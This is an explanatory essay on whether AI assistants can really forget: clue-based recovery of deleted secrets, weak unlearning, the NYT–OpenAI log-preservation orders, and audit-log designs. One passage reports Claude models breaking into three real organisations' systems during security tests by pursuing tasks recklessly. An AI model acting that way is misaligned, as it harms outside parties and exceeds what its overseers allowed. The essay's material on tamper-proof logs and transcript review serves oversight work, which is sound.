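In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a problem such clues can be. They wrote 456 secrets by hand and hid them in 15 invented conversation histories, each covering one to three months, with an average of 2,893 messages per history. For each secret, they marked the messages that state it, called disclosures, and about eight clues that don't. They also listed every minimal combination of clues that would let a reader work out the secret.

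A deletion succeeds only if it removes every disclosure and at least one clue from each of these combinations. If D is the set of disclosures and X is everything deleted, the condition is:

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set of clues S

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to forget that Daniel is having regular hospital treatment. It deletes the note that says so but still has three others:

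- E1: Daniel has asked about sick pay.
- E2: Daniel is away every third Tuesday.
- E3: Daniel needs a parking space near the hospital.

Suppose also that E1 and E2 together would reveal the secret, as would E2 and E3 together. The sufficient sets are {E1, E2} and {E2, E3}. Deleting only E1 is not enough, because E2 and E3 remain. Deleting both E1 and E3 protects the secret, but so does deleting only E2, which leaves Ruth with more of her notes.

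Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four language models and measured two things after each deletion. Native recovery, which measures what the assistant is likely to bring up, is how often the model can answer a question about the secret using whatever the memory system retrieves. Residual recovery is how often the same model can answer when the researchers skip the retrieval and give it every surviving record that came from a disclosure or a clue, so it measures what someone could still get out of the assistant's memory.

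The researchers first deleted the disclosure and every stored record derived from it, but residual recovery stayed at 85–99%. They then let the language model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 that the memory system had retrieved as relevant to the request, and residual recovery was still 39–76%.

| Memory design | What it stores | Residual recovery without the disclosure | Residual recovery after guided deletion | Native recovery after guided deletion |
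|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn RAG | Messages word for word, retrieved one at a time | 96–99% | 41–46% | 8–11% |
| Session RAG | The same messages, retrieved a whole session at a time | 97–99% | 54–64% | 4–11% |
| MemoryBank | Messages and daily summaries | 93–99% | 72–76% | 13–17% |
| Nemori | Narratives rewritten by topic | 85–94% | 52–57% | 25–33% |
| LightMem | Merged summaries without the original text | 89–94% | 39–43% | 20–23% |

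The column for deleting only the disclosure shows why tracking copies doesn't solve this problem. The researchers had already removed the stored copies, and two of the designs make no summaries that could contain one. Most of the clues also came before the disclosure, so they can't have been derived from it. Even a complete graph like DeLLM's would have no arrow from the disclosure to a parking request made a month earlier.

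Native recovery can give false reassurance. With one model, Turn RAG had 10.3% native and 44.3% residual recovery after the guided deletion. By this measure, questioning the assistant would have missed at least 77% of the secrets that the model could still work out, compared with 5% before any deletion. The guided deletion removes the clues that are easiest to find, and those left behind are also hard to find with a later question.

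### Why the clean-up misses clues

Removing a fact required deleting three clues on average and never more than five, so ten deletions should have been enough. But the 20 messages offered to the model contained only about half the clues. In a subset of the tests, deleting all 20 barely helped, while letting the model choose ten from a pool of 60 lowered the rate at which the fact could still be recovered by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points.

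In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Working this out takes four links: who hired the firm, who owns it, whom the owner is married to, and what job the spouse has. Each link has two clues, and either is enough, so 16 different combinations of four clues reveal the secret. To break a link, the assistant must delete both of its clues. The pool of 20 records contained only two of the eight clues, and the model correctly deleted both, but they belonged to different links, so the secret could still be recovered. The other six clues were mostly ordinary business records that shared little wording with the request, so a search by similarity ranked some of them very low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following the names of people and firms from record to record could have found them.

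Residual recovery is a harsh test, because a real intruder would have to find the right clues among thousands of messages. The researchers also gave every secret a trail, and nobody knows how many real secrets have one. But someone who already suspects that Daniel is ill and gets hold of Ruth's notes can run as many searches as they like.

### When the user simply asks

In both of these studies, the deletion started from the right message. Real users are more likely to type "please forget my old address" and leave the assistant to find it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested this with BEMULA, a set of 50 invented dialogues containing 135 requests to forget. The requests are of six types:

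- a single fact
- a combination of facts
- a whole category, such as everything medical
- a conclusion that the user never stated but that follows from other facts
- everything from a particular period
- an old fact that the user wants to replace with a new one

Each dialogue has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests to forget. A system gets no credit for forgetting a fact if it can't answer a question about that fact in the second version either. It passes on a request only if it stops revealing the information, resists five kinds of trick question, keeps unrelated facts and can still learn new ones.

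Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a model that read the whole dialogue. No combination of system and model passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. This measure is very strict, because a request can fail if the system never remembered an unrelated fact it was supposed to keep. On a simpler test, which checked only whether a direct question still revealed the information, the memory systems avoided revealing it 7% to 41% of the time.

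Often a request to forget something never affected the stored notes. The simplest system saved "please forget this" as one more message. Another merged its notes only in a separate process that ran later, so it couldn't act on the request during the dialogue. LangMem did delete information, but with one of the models it deleted too much, including a street address nobody had asked it to forget.

With the two stronger models, the systems seemed to replace old facts almost reliably, but they often revealed the old value when asked trick questions. Requests covering a category or a period of time were the hardest, and Ruth might well make one, such as "forget anything medical about my colleagues". The exact rates may differ in real use, because the dialogues are synthetic and the systems are mostly research software without the delete buttons of a commercial product. But a user who asks an assistant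 to forget something should still check whether anything has changed.

### Text that outlasts the chat

Deleting a record may also leave its contents on the device. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, a Georgia Tech study by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, examined apps that run a language model entirely on a phone. People choose these apps for privacy, since no company keeps a log of the conversation. While it runs, the app holds the text in the phone's working memory, along with a cache of numbers that lets the model produce each new word without reprocessing the whole conversation. When the user deletes the chat, the app stops keeping track of this material but doesn't overwrite it.

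In one study, researchers gave invented project notes, including a PIN, to ten Android apps in 60 set-ups. After deleting the chats, they copied the apps' working memory and recovered everything in the active context window, along with roughly a third of the older material that no longer fitted in it. They could also load the recovered data into a new session and question the model about the deleted chat.

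The method works only while the app is still running, and the researchers had full administrator access to their test phone. They designed it for criminal investigators who have seized a device. We can't conclude much from it about assistants that run on a company's servers, but it does show that an empty chat list is poor evidence that the chats have been erased.

### Destroying the key

Deleting a fact from a database can also leave copies behind. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. If Alice deletes her message, the code is still in the summary, the note and the profile, and perhaps also in the database's unused space and last night's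 backup.

The researchers found this kind of residue in mem0, an open-source memory system. They used its delete function on every memory that matched any of three secrets. No live memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in mem0's files, partly because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

Cryptographic erasure avoids having to find every copy. The system stores its records in encrypted form, and to erase a record it destroys the key. The copy in the backup then becomes unreadable too. But if each record has a separate key, destroying the key to Alice's message leaves the summary readable. Ameur and colleagues therefore built Linera, which calculates the key to each derived record from the keys to everything the model read when writing it:

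key to the summary = H(keys to the records the model read, the summary's own secret value)

Nobody can feasibly calculate the function H without all of its inputs. Linera calculates the keys from a master secret as needed. To forget Alice's message, it changes the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key, while the keys to other original messages still work. Without that key, nobody can calculate the summary's key, and without the summary's key, nobody can calculate the profile's key. Linera can do this without locating any of these records.

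In a test, the researchers planted 35 secrets in long conversations, had a small language model write the memories, and then asked for the secrets to be forgotten. They assumed an attacker who had every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover something about all 35 secrets, compared with 22 when each record had a separate key and none with Linera. When a larger model wrote the memories, the figures for the three methods, in the same order, were 70, 67 and zero out of 71.

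This protection can destroy a lot of useful memory. In a typical set-up, where the model read a whole session and some earlier memories before writing new ones, forgetting a random 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories. The reason is that each memory depended on so many messages. If a memory depends on f messages and the user forgets a fraction p of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about:

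(1 − p)^f

Memories in this setup depended on 167 messages on average. With p = 1%, a memory with that many sources would survive with probability 0.99^167, or about 19%. The measured survival rate was higher, at 25%, because some memories had far fewer sources.

Counting only the three most similar records as sources reduced the loss to 19.4% but left the topics of three secrets readable. Having the model write its notes from four messages at a time, without looking at older memories, worked much better. Forgetting 1% of the messages then erased only 3.9% of the notes in a test on two conversations. With the larger model, the loss was 3.8%, and the assistant also answered questions better than it did with notes from whole sessions. The software can also rewrite lost memories from the remaining messages, which restored answer quality in the larger test. So the 74.8% loss results from a common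 design, and a developer who expects deletion requests can avoid most of it.

Ameur and colleagues tested only models with up to seven billion weights. Larger models may copy secrets more or less often, but this wouldn't affect the guarantee, which depends on the keys. The guarantee does assume that the original messages are independent of each other. If Alice mentions her door code in two messages, she has to have the assistant forget both, and the clues about Daniel's treatment would remain readable for the same reason. The guarantee also doesn't cover the device's working memory at the moment of deletion, or copies that have already left the system, such as the one at the outside invoice service.

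### Facts in a model's weights

Once a provider has trained a model on a conversation, deleting the chat or destroying its key makes no difference to that model's weights.

The surest way to remove a fact is to retrain the model without the text that contains it, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper "unlearning" methods. These adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the fact, though the model may still contain it.

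Compressing a model can bring back a fact after unlearning. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and unlearning usually changes each weight so little that the rounding cancels the change. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that in a model with eight billion weights, even a large adjustment changes each weight by about 0.000001, while the steps between rounded values in a common 4-bit format are about 0.00084, more than 800 times as large. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that over 99.9% of weights could round to the same value as before the unlearning, and that compression brought back more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings.

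*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on another model of this size. Compressing the models to 8 bits did no harm, but at 4 bits forgotten content returned, even in models that had passed a check before compression. No method achieved thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression all at once.

An attacker may be able to recover information that a model has supposedly forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which such information came out when someone rephrased the question or translated it into another language. A little further training on related text can also revive it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recovering private information from the scores a model gives to possible next words, with no extra training and no access to the model's inner workings.

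Some newer methods withstand compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents one tested on books and news articles. After 4-bit compression, the model still reproduced little of the forgotten text word for word. Its score for knowing the contents fell for the books but rose from about 19 to 29 for the news articles, so some facts from the articles had returned without the original wording.

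Tests of unlearning also need control questions, because compressing a model can change its answers on any subject. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) proposes counting a recovered answer as evidence of failed forgetting only if answers to matched control questions haven't changed by a similar amount.

These experiments mostly tested material that a model had clearly learned. A model may never learn a single email that well, so Daniel's news is probably safer in the weights than in a saved note. But if the news did become recoverable, the provider would have no dependable way to remove it from that model. The provider could block answers about Daniel, which would only suppress the news, and leave the email out when training the next model. It's much easier to keep material from opened mailboxes out of the training data from the start.

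## When must a record be kept?

Even if Ruth's provider could erase every copy of a chat about Daniel as soon as she asked, other people might have good reasons to stop it. A court may need the chat as evidence, and an investigator may need it to find out why an agent did something harmful. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, and the filings in that case show the benefits and drawbacks of such a duty in unusual detail.

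### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes gives users the text of articles they would otherwise have to pay for. Users' chats are evidence on the second allegation because the alleged copies would appear in ChatGPT's replies.

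In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep every chat. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence, refused, but asked whether the company could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. The publishers tried again in May, arguing that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

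According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose chats OpenAI never stores. So if Ruth had deleted a chat about Daniel from her own account in June 2025, OpenAI would have moved it to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. If she had used her employer's Enterprise account, OpenAI would have deleted the chat as usual.

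The best argument for the order is that deletions could bias a sample of chats. OpenAI had tens of billions of chats, far too many to examine, so both sides accepted that they would have to use a sample. In a second *Order* three days after the first, Wang (2025) declined to reconsider and repeated an example from the January hearing: someone finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did this, a sample of the remaining chats would show less copying than had actually occurred.

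How much this matters depends on what share of chats users delete and how much more often those chats contain copied articles, and nobody knew either number. Suppose users delete a tenth of all chats, and deleted chats are five times as likely as the rest to contain a copied article. If the rate of copying in the remaining chats is r, the true rate is 0.9r + 0.1 × 5r = 1.4r, so the sample understates the copying by more than a quarter. If people who delete chats behave like everyone else, the sample is accurate without the deleted chats.

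In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence that users deleted chats to hide evidence. It had told the Times about its deletion policy in February 2024, and the newspaper had waited ten months to object. OpenAI also argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims. The objection was particularly strong for the API, where customers can't choose individual logs to delete and so couldn't have hidden anything that way.

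The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

The inference is reasonable, but it mainly justifies checking whether deleted chats differ from other chats. Wang had invited proposals for that check, and OpenAI reports that she endorsed its proposal at a hearing on 27 May but left the order in place. Comparing a few weeks of deleted chats might have settled the question without holding everyone's chats for months. Users had almost no say, and an outsider's motion to join the case and object failed on procedural grounds.

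OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), entered on 9 October, left two smaller duties. OpenAI had to keep storing what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were. Most of the domains look like news sites, such as time.news and newsdirectory3.com. This narrower duty fits the publishers' concern much better than the original order did, because it targets accounts that someone has reason to suspect.

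### Twenty million conversations

The later, better-known dispute was about different chats, which OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) says the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over the relevant chats, but in October 2025 the publishers asked for all 20 million.

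In a brief that December, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats had any particular relevance to their claims, or between 200 and 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to find them by searching for key terms and matching strings of words. The parties could study the rest through labels that describe each chat's topic without showing its text.

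OpenAI also argued that removing names doesn't make a chat harmless. Its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but wasn't designed to remove an account of someone's finances or immigration status. A chat about how to support a colleague through chemotherapy would have stayed readable too, and if it mentioned the printing budget and the March start date, anyone from Ruth's office could have recognised Daniel. OpenAI pointed out that the same court had let the Times withhold its staff's chat logs, which contained the same kind of private material.

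Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises the reasoning. Chats that contain no articles could still be relevant to fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, because they show what people use ChatGPT for. Wang thought three safeguards protected users adequately: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the publishers could do with the chats.

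The publishers needed a way to check OpenAI's claims about ordinary use, and they had little reason to trust OpenAI's own labels. But they could have tested the labels by reading a few thousand chats, which would have exposed far fewer people. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied with the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

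In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that the company deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions continued after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, and to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called the allegations "blatantly false". In August OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026).

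OpenAI had fought to withhold the chats but now relies on them. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample, about one in every 830,000 chats. The publishers, who had demanded the chats, now want to keep OpenAI from using them. Records can clear someone as well as incriminate them, and if a company deletes a lot, a court may assume the worst about what is missing.

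*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting on 2 November 2026 for a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

### Logs that European law requires

A lawsuit creates a duty to keep records after somebody has complained, but the EU's AI Act creates one in advance for "high-risk" systems, such as those intended for recruitment or credit scoring. People who lose a job or a loan because of such a system can hardly challenge the decision if nobody recorded how it was made. The bank customer in *Pankki S*, for example, had something to ask for only because the bank had kept a log.

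Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to automatically record, throughout its lifetime, events that help identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Under both articles, a different period applies if another law sets one, especially data-protection law. The Act sets no maximum, so the GDPR's limit on storage determines when the logs must be deleted.

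These articles mostly don't require anyone to store whole conversations. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, they require logs that include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the names of the people who checked the result. The Act doesn't require a log of every face the system failed to match.

An ordinary assistant doesn't become a high-risk system by searching for an invoice. But suppose Ruth's employer sets up an assistant to allocate work according to people's personal traits, which is one of the uses the Act lists. If the assistant passed Daniel over for a project after reading a note about his illness, a log showing that it had loaded the note might be the only evidence of what happened. The log could identify the note by number and leave out the diagnosis, although Daniel would need the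 note itself to prove his case.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. (This is a separate amendment from the unfinished changes to the GDPR.)

### Finding out what an agent did

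Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company found the incidents by reviewing the test transcripts. An agent free to erase its own traces could hide mistakes as serious as these.

A list of only the models' actions would have revealed the break-ins by showing connections to outside systems, but it would have helped much less to explain why they happened. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. If they had no way of knowing this, the fault was mainly in the set-up. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly,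 though it found no attempt to conceal anything. Investigators have to read what a model saw and wrote before it acted to reach a conclusion like that.

The transcripts also let Anthropic correct its investigation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an automated search of 141,000 transcripts initially missed a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. If it had deleted the first batch after the search, nobody could have caught the error. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on the company's account.

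This is a strong case for keeping full text, and doing so poses little risk to privacy, because records of a company's own tests usually contain nothing told in confidence. (They may contain whatever a model saw inside the systems it broke into, which is a reason to restrict who can read them.) But if Ruth's mailbox agent broke into the printing firm's website to fetch the invoice, investigators would want the same detail about its reasoning, and the transcript would include Daniel's email.

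### Misuse and flagged chats

Providers keep some users' chats to catch people who misuse their products. Someone running a scam can spread the work over many chats that each look harmless, and has good reason to delete them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and attempts to influence public opinion. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

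This is why Anthropic may keep flagged chats for years, and their safety scores even longer. Keeping the scores longer makes sense, since a score can help to recognise a repeat offender and reveals much less than the conversation. OpenAI also has an exception for legal or security reasons, but gives no end date for it.

A flag indicates only a suspicion, and an automated filter often raises it. Suppose Ruth pastes the message about the former employee with a knife into Claude and asks what she should do. A filter could flag the chat as violent, and Anthropic could then keep the whole conversation for two years. If a person lifted the flag after reviewing it, it would no longer be a reason to keep the conversation longer.

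### Deaths and warnings

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone, which became the basis of the lawsuit they filed against OpenAI that August. If he had deleted them, his parents might never have known to ask about ChatGPT.

In another case, the family had only part of the record. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted videos of chats in which ChatGPT seemed to agree with his delusions that people were plotting against him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December and alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the complete chats.

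Adams, like Daniel, was a third party, and someone else's chats could show what led to her death. So the interests of third parties don't always favour forgetting. A summary is almost useless in cases like these, because the dispute is about what ChatGPT said and how it replied as the user got worse. But a family needs only one person's chats, and a court can decide which parts to release, so these cases don't show that a provider should keep everybody's chats in case somebody dies.

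Keeping a record is also different from acting on it. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over messages about gun violence. Staff had debated telling the Canadian police, but the company decided the messages didn't show a credible and imminent threat. It contacted the police after the attack and later loosened its criteria for reporting.

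OpenAI already had the messages and its staff had read them, so longer retention would not have prevented this. The question was when to report. The case for reporting early resembles the rule in *Tarasoff* (1976), a case in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and then killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if this means breaking a confidence.

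A therapist, though, knows the patient and sees a few dozen people. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. Suppose 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are planning an attack, and a filter wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real attacker. Many of them would be writing fiction or describing their own fears, and a visit from armed police could harm some of them. Enough human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but they have to read the chats.

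### Proving what an agent did for you

Users may need records for their own protection. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt had kept a screenshot. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said and awarded about C$800.

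This need is greater when an agent acts for its user, because the agent can make commitments that the user never sees. Suppose Ruth's agent pays the printing firm £4,800 instead of £480, and her manager asks who approved it. She would want to show what she asked for, which document the agent relied on, what amount it sent and whether it asked her first. All of this concerns the invoice, so the record would be just as useful to her if it listed Daniel's message only as "opened at 10:42, not an invoice".

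Ruth may want the log kept when her provider doesn't. If the agent misread the invoice, the log is evidence against the company that made the agent, which usually also stores the log. A user who can download a copy doesn't have to depend on the company to keep the log.

### Who needs the text

These claims differ in how much they require:

| Who wants the record | Would a record of actions be enough? | Whose text do they need? |
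|---|---|---|
| Publishers suing over copied articles | For most chats, if they can check the labels | Users whose chats contain the articles |
| Someone challenging a high-risk system | Often, to show what the system used | Usually only their own |
| Investigators of an agent's break-in | To find it, but not to explain it | Whoever appears in that agent's transcript |
| Staff looking for misuse | No | People whose chats a filter has flagged |
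| The family of someone who died | No | One user |
| A user proving what an agent did | Usually, unless the dispute is about its exact words | Their own |

Nearly everyone who needs the text of conversations needs it for only a few users, and can usually identify them. A record of actions can cover all users at much lower risk. The 2025 order was unusual because it required keeping the text of nearly all consumer users' conversations to learn about a few users.

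The strongest argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows in advance which chats will matter. Raine's parents could not have asked OpenAI to preserve his chats before he died, and Anthropic could not have known which transcripts contained the fourth break-in. But any conversation might become evidence of something, so the same argument would justify recording every phone call. A record's possible usefulness has to be weighed against the effect of keeping it on people who have done nothing wrong.

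Keeping text also means that others can demand it later. OpenAI kept the 20 million chats for its users' convenience, and a court then ordered it to hand them to the publishers suing it, in a dispute that didn't involve those users. By the publishers' estimate, at least 19,998,800 of the chats had no particular relevance to the case. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not "at this time" give anyone the deleted chats it still holds, but a judge could later order it to.

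People may also stop confiding in assistants. OpenAI argued that users speak freely only if they believe deletion works. The company had an obvious interest in saying so and offered no measurements, though it submitted examples of public alarm at the order. People with the most to lose, such as someone asking about an abusive partner or their immigration status, would probably be the most deterred, and they are also among the people an assistant can help most.

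A user like Ruth could have read about the 2025 order in the news and stopped typing things about Daniel into ChatGPT, but Daniel couldn't take that precaution.

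## Can forgetting be reconciled with accountability?

Most people who need a record of what an assistant did don't need the assistant to remember it. Ruth's manager, for example, could check the £4,800 payment in a log that the assistant never reads. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an agent accountable without trustworthy evidence of what it did. But that evidence can be kept outside the assistant's memory, and much of it can leave out Daniel's diagnosis.

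### Keeping the log in a separate store

A company can erase the assistant's memory and keep an audit log for a fixed time in a place the assistant can't read. Microsoft does something similar for employers that use Copilot. It copies prompts and replies to a hidden folder in each user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them with legal-discovery tools. If an employer keeps messages for 30 days and an employee deletes a chat on the tenth day, the chat disappears from her screen, but staff can find it for at least 20 more days. Even when the policy is to delete everything after one day, deletion can take 16 days.

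The hidden copy contains Daniel's news only if Ruth typed it or Copilot repeated it. A transcript of an agent's work is riskier. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can retrieve transcripts of agent sessions on employees' own computers for six years by default. These transcripts include the agent's tool use, so they could contain an email it opened.

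The separation also has to stop the agent from changing the log. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the agent could erase the evidence. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file, which a malicious add-on can overwrite. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a call from NIST, the US standards agency, for logs that agents can't tamper with. But a complete log is an attractive target, because it may hold all the personal data the agent retrieved. A separate store therefore keeps Daniel's diagnosis out of the holiday rota, but thieves, courts or the employer's staff could still get it.

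### Recording actions without content

Microsoft also has an audit log for Copilot. It records who used Copilot, when and in which application, and which emails and files Copilot opened, but not the text of conversations. For the invoice search, the log would show that Copilot opened Daniel's message without showing what he wrote.

Anyone with access to the mailbox can still use the entry to find the message. For agents that companies build with Copilot Studio, the log contains only an identifier for each conversation, but compliance staff can use another Microsoft tool to try to fetch the transcript. Administrators can prevent this by setting the retention period for the text to zero days.

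File names can also reveal secrets. Microsoft's entries can include them, and a name like "Chemotherapy dates.docx" suggests that someone is being treated for cancer. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* describes a similar log, which the company keeps for six years. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has left the names of files and documents out of the log's entries, and it applied the change to older entries too. OpenAI keeps its equivalent log for 30 days, and companies that want to keep it longer have to download it.

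Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, proposes a finer division. To enforce a rule against emailing people outside the company, software needs the part of the address after the @ sign, but not the recipient's name or the message. Oswal's system therefore sorts each field of an action into one of three groups:

- It passes on harmless fields that a rule might need, such as the number of attachments.
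- It reduces identifying fields to something less revealing, such as an address to its domain.
- It keeps everything else, including the body of an email, on the customer's own systems.

The log also stores a digest of the full details, a short string calculated from them that changes if anyone alters a single letter. If there is a dispute, the customer can produce the original and an auditor can check that it matches. Oswal reports running the system only in a few private pilots, and an early version of one filter kept the identifier it was supposed to remove.

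Anyone who can guess the original can also check that guess against the digest. Nobody is likely to guess a whole email, but a short note can be easy to guess. Suppose an assistant writes notes in the form "Ruth's colleague [name] has [illness]". With 50 colleagues and 200 illnesses, there are only 10,000 possible notes, and a laptop could test them all in less than a second. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

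Filtering the text is an alternative to leaving it out. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions of a developer's work with coding agents. The raw logs contained 1,326 records with strings that looked like passwords or access keys, and only 44 of these records were the developer's own prompts. The rest were the agents' messages and commands, so the agents had been copying secrets. A version of the log filtered before storage contained no such strings. But this filter, like Recall's, would probably miss text without a recognisable pattern, such as Daniel's news.

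A log of actions also leaves questions open. It could show that Ruth approved the £4,800 payment, but not whether she noticed the extra zero. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that a record of an approval can't establish what the approver understood.

### Sealing the text

If investigators may need the text, a company can keep it encrypted. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system that encrypts the details of each action with a separate key. It leaves basic facts readable, such as the time and the tool the agent used. Each entry contains a digest of the one before it:

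previous-entry field of entry i = H(entry i − 1)

If someone alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry. The system also regularly publishes a digest of recent entries on a public blockchain, so outsiders can check that the company hasn't rewritten the whole log. In tests on synthetic workloads, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries and added about 48 millionths of a second to each action.

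An auditor who is investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive just those three keys, so Ruth's employer could open the entry for the payment and leave Daniel's email sealed. But the system calculates the keys for a batch of actions from a single batch key:

key to action i = F(batch key, identifier of action i)

A court that orders the company to hand over the batch key can open everything in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that selective access works only in a cooperative audit. They also don't guarantee that every action reaches the recorder, and they deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, which people investigating an agent's break-in may need most.

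Oswal objects to encrypted audit logs because the organisation under investigation usually holds the key. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the outside services an agent uses sign receipts for what it did and encrypt them so that only the agent's owner can read them. The agent can't forge these receipts, but if the owner loses the key, nobody can read them.

Another option is to split the key among several trustees so that, for example, any three of five can open a record together. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes "transparent decryption", in which trustees use their shares only after someone has logged the request. Researchers have proposed using it for search warrants. As long as the trustees follow the rules, nobody can secretly open the record of Daniel's email. If Daniel knew about the log, he could check it for the request himself.

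In *aiAuthZ* (2026), encrypted text can also expire. After the retention period, software clears the text but leaves its entry in place and records the redaction in the log. The chain of digests still matches because the system calculates it from the decisions and from digests of the content, not from the encrypted text. A system can therefore erase most of what a log contains and still prevent anyone from secretly altering it.

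### Deletion receipts

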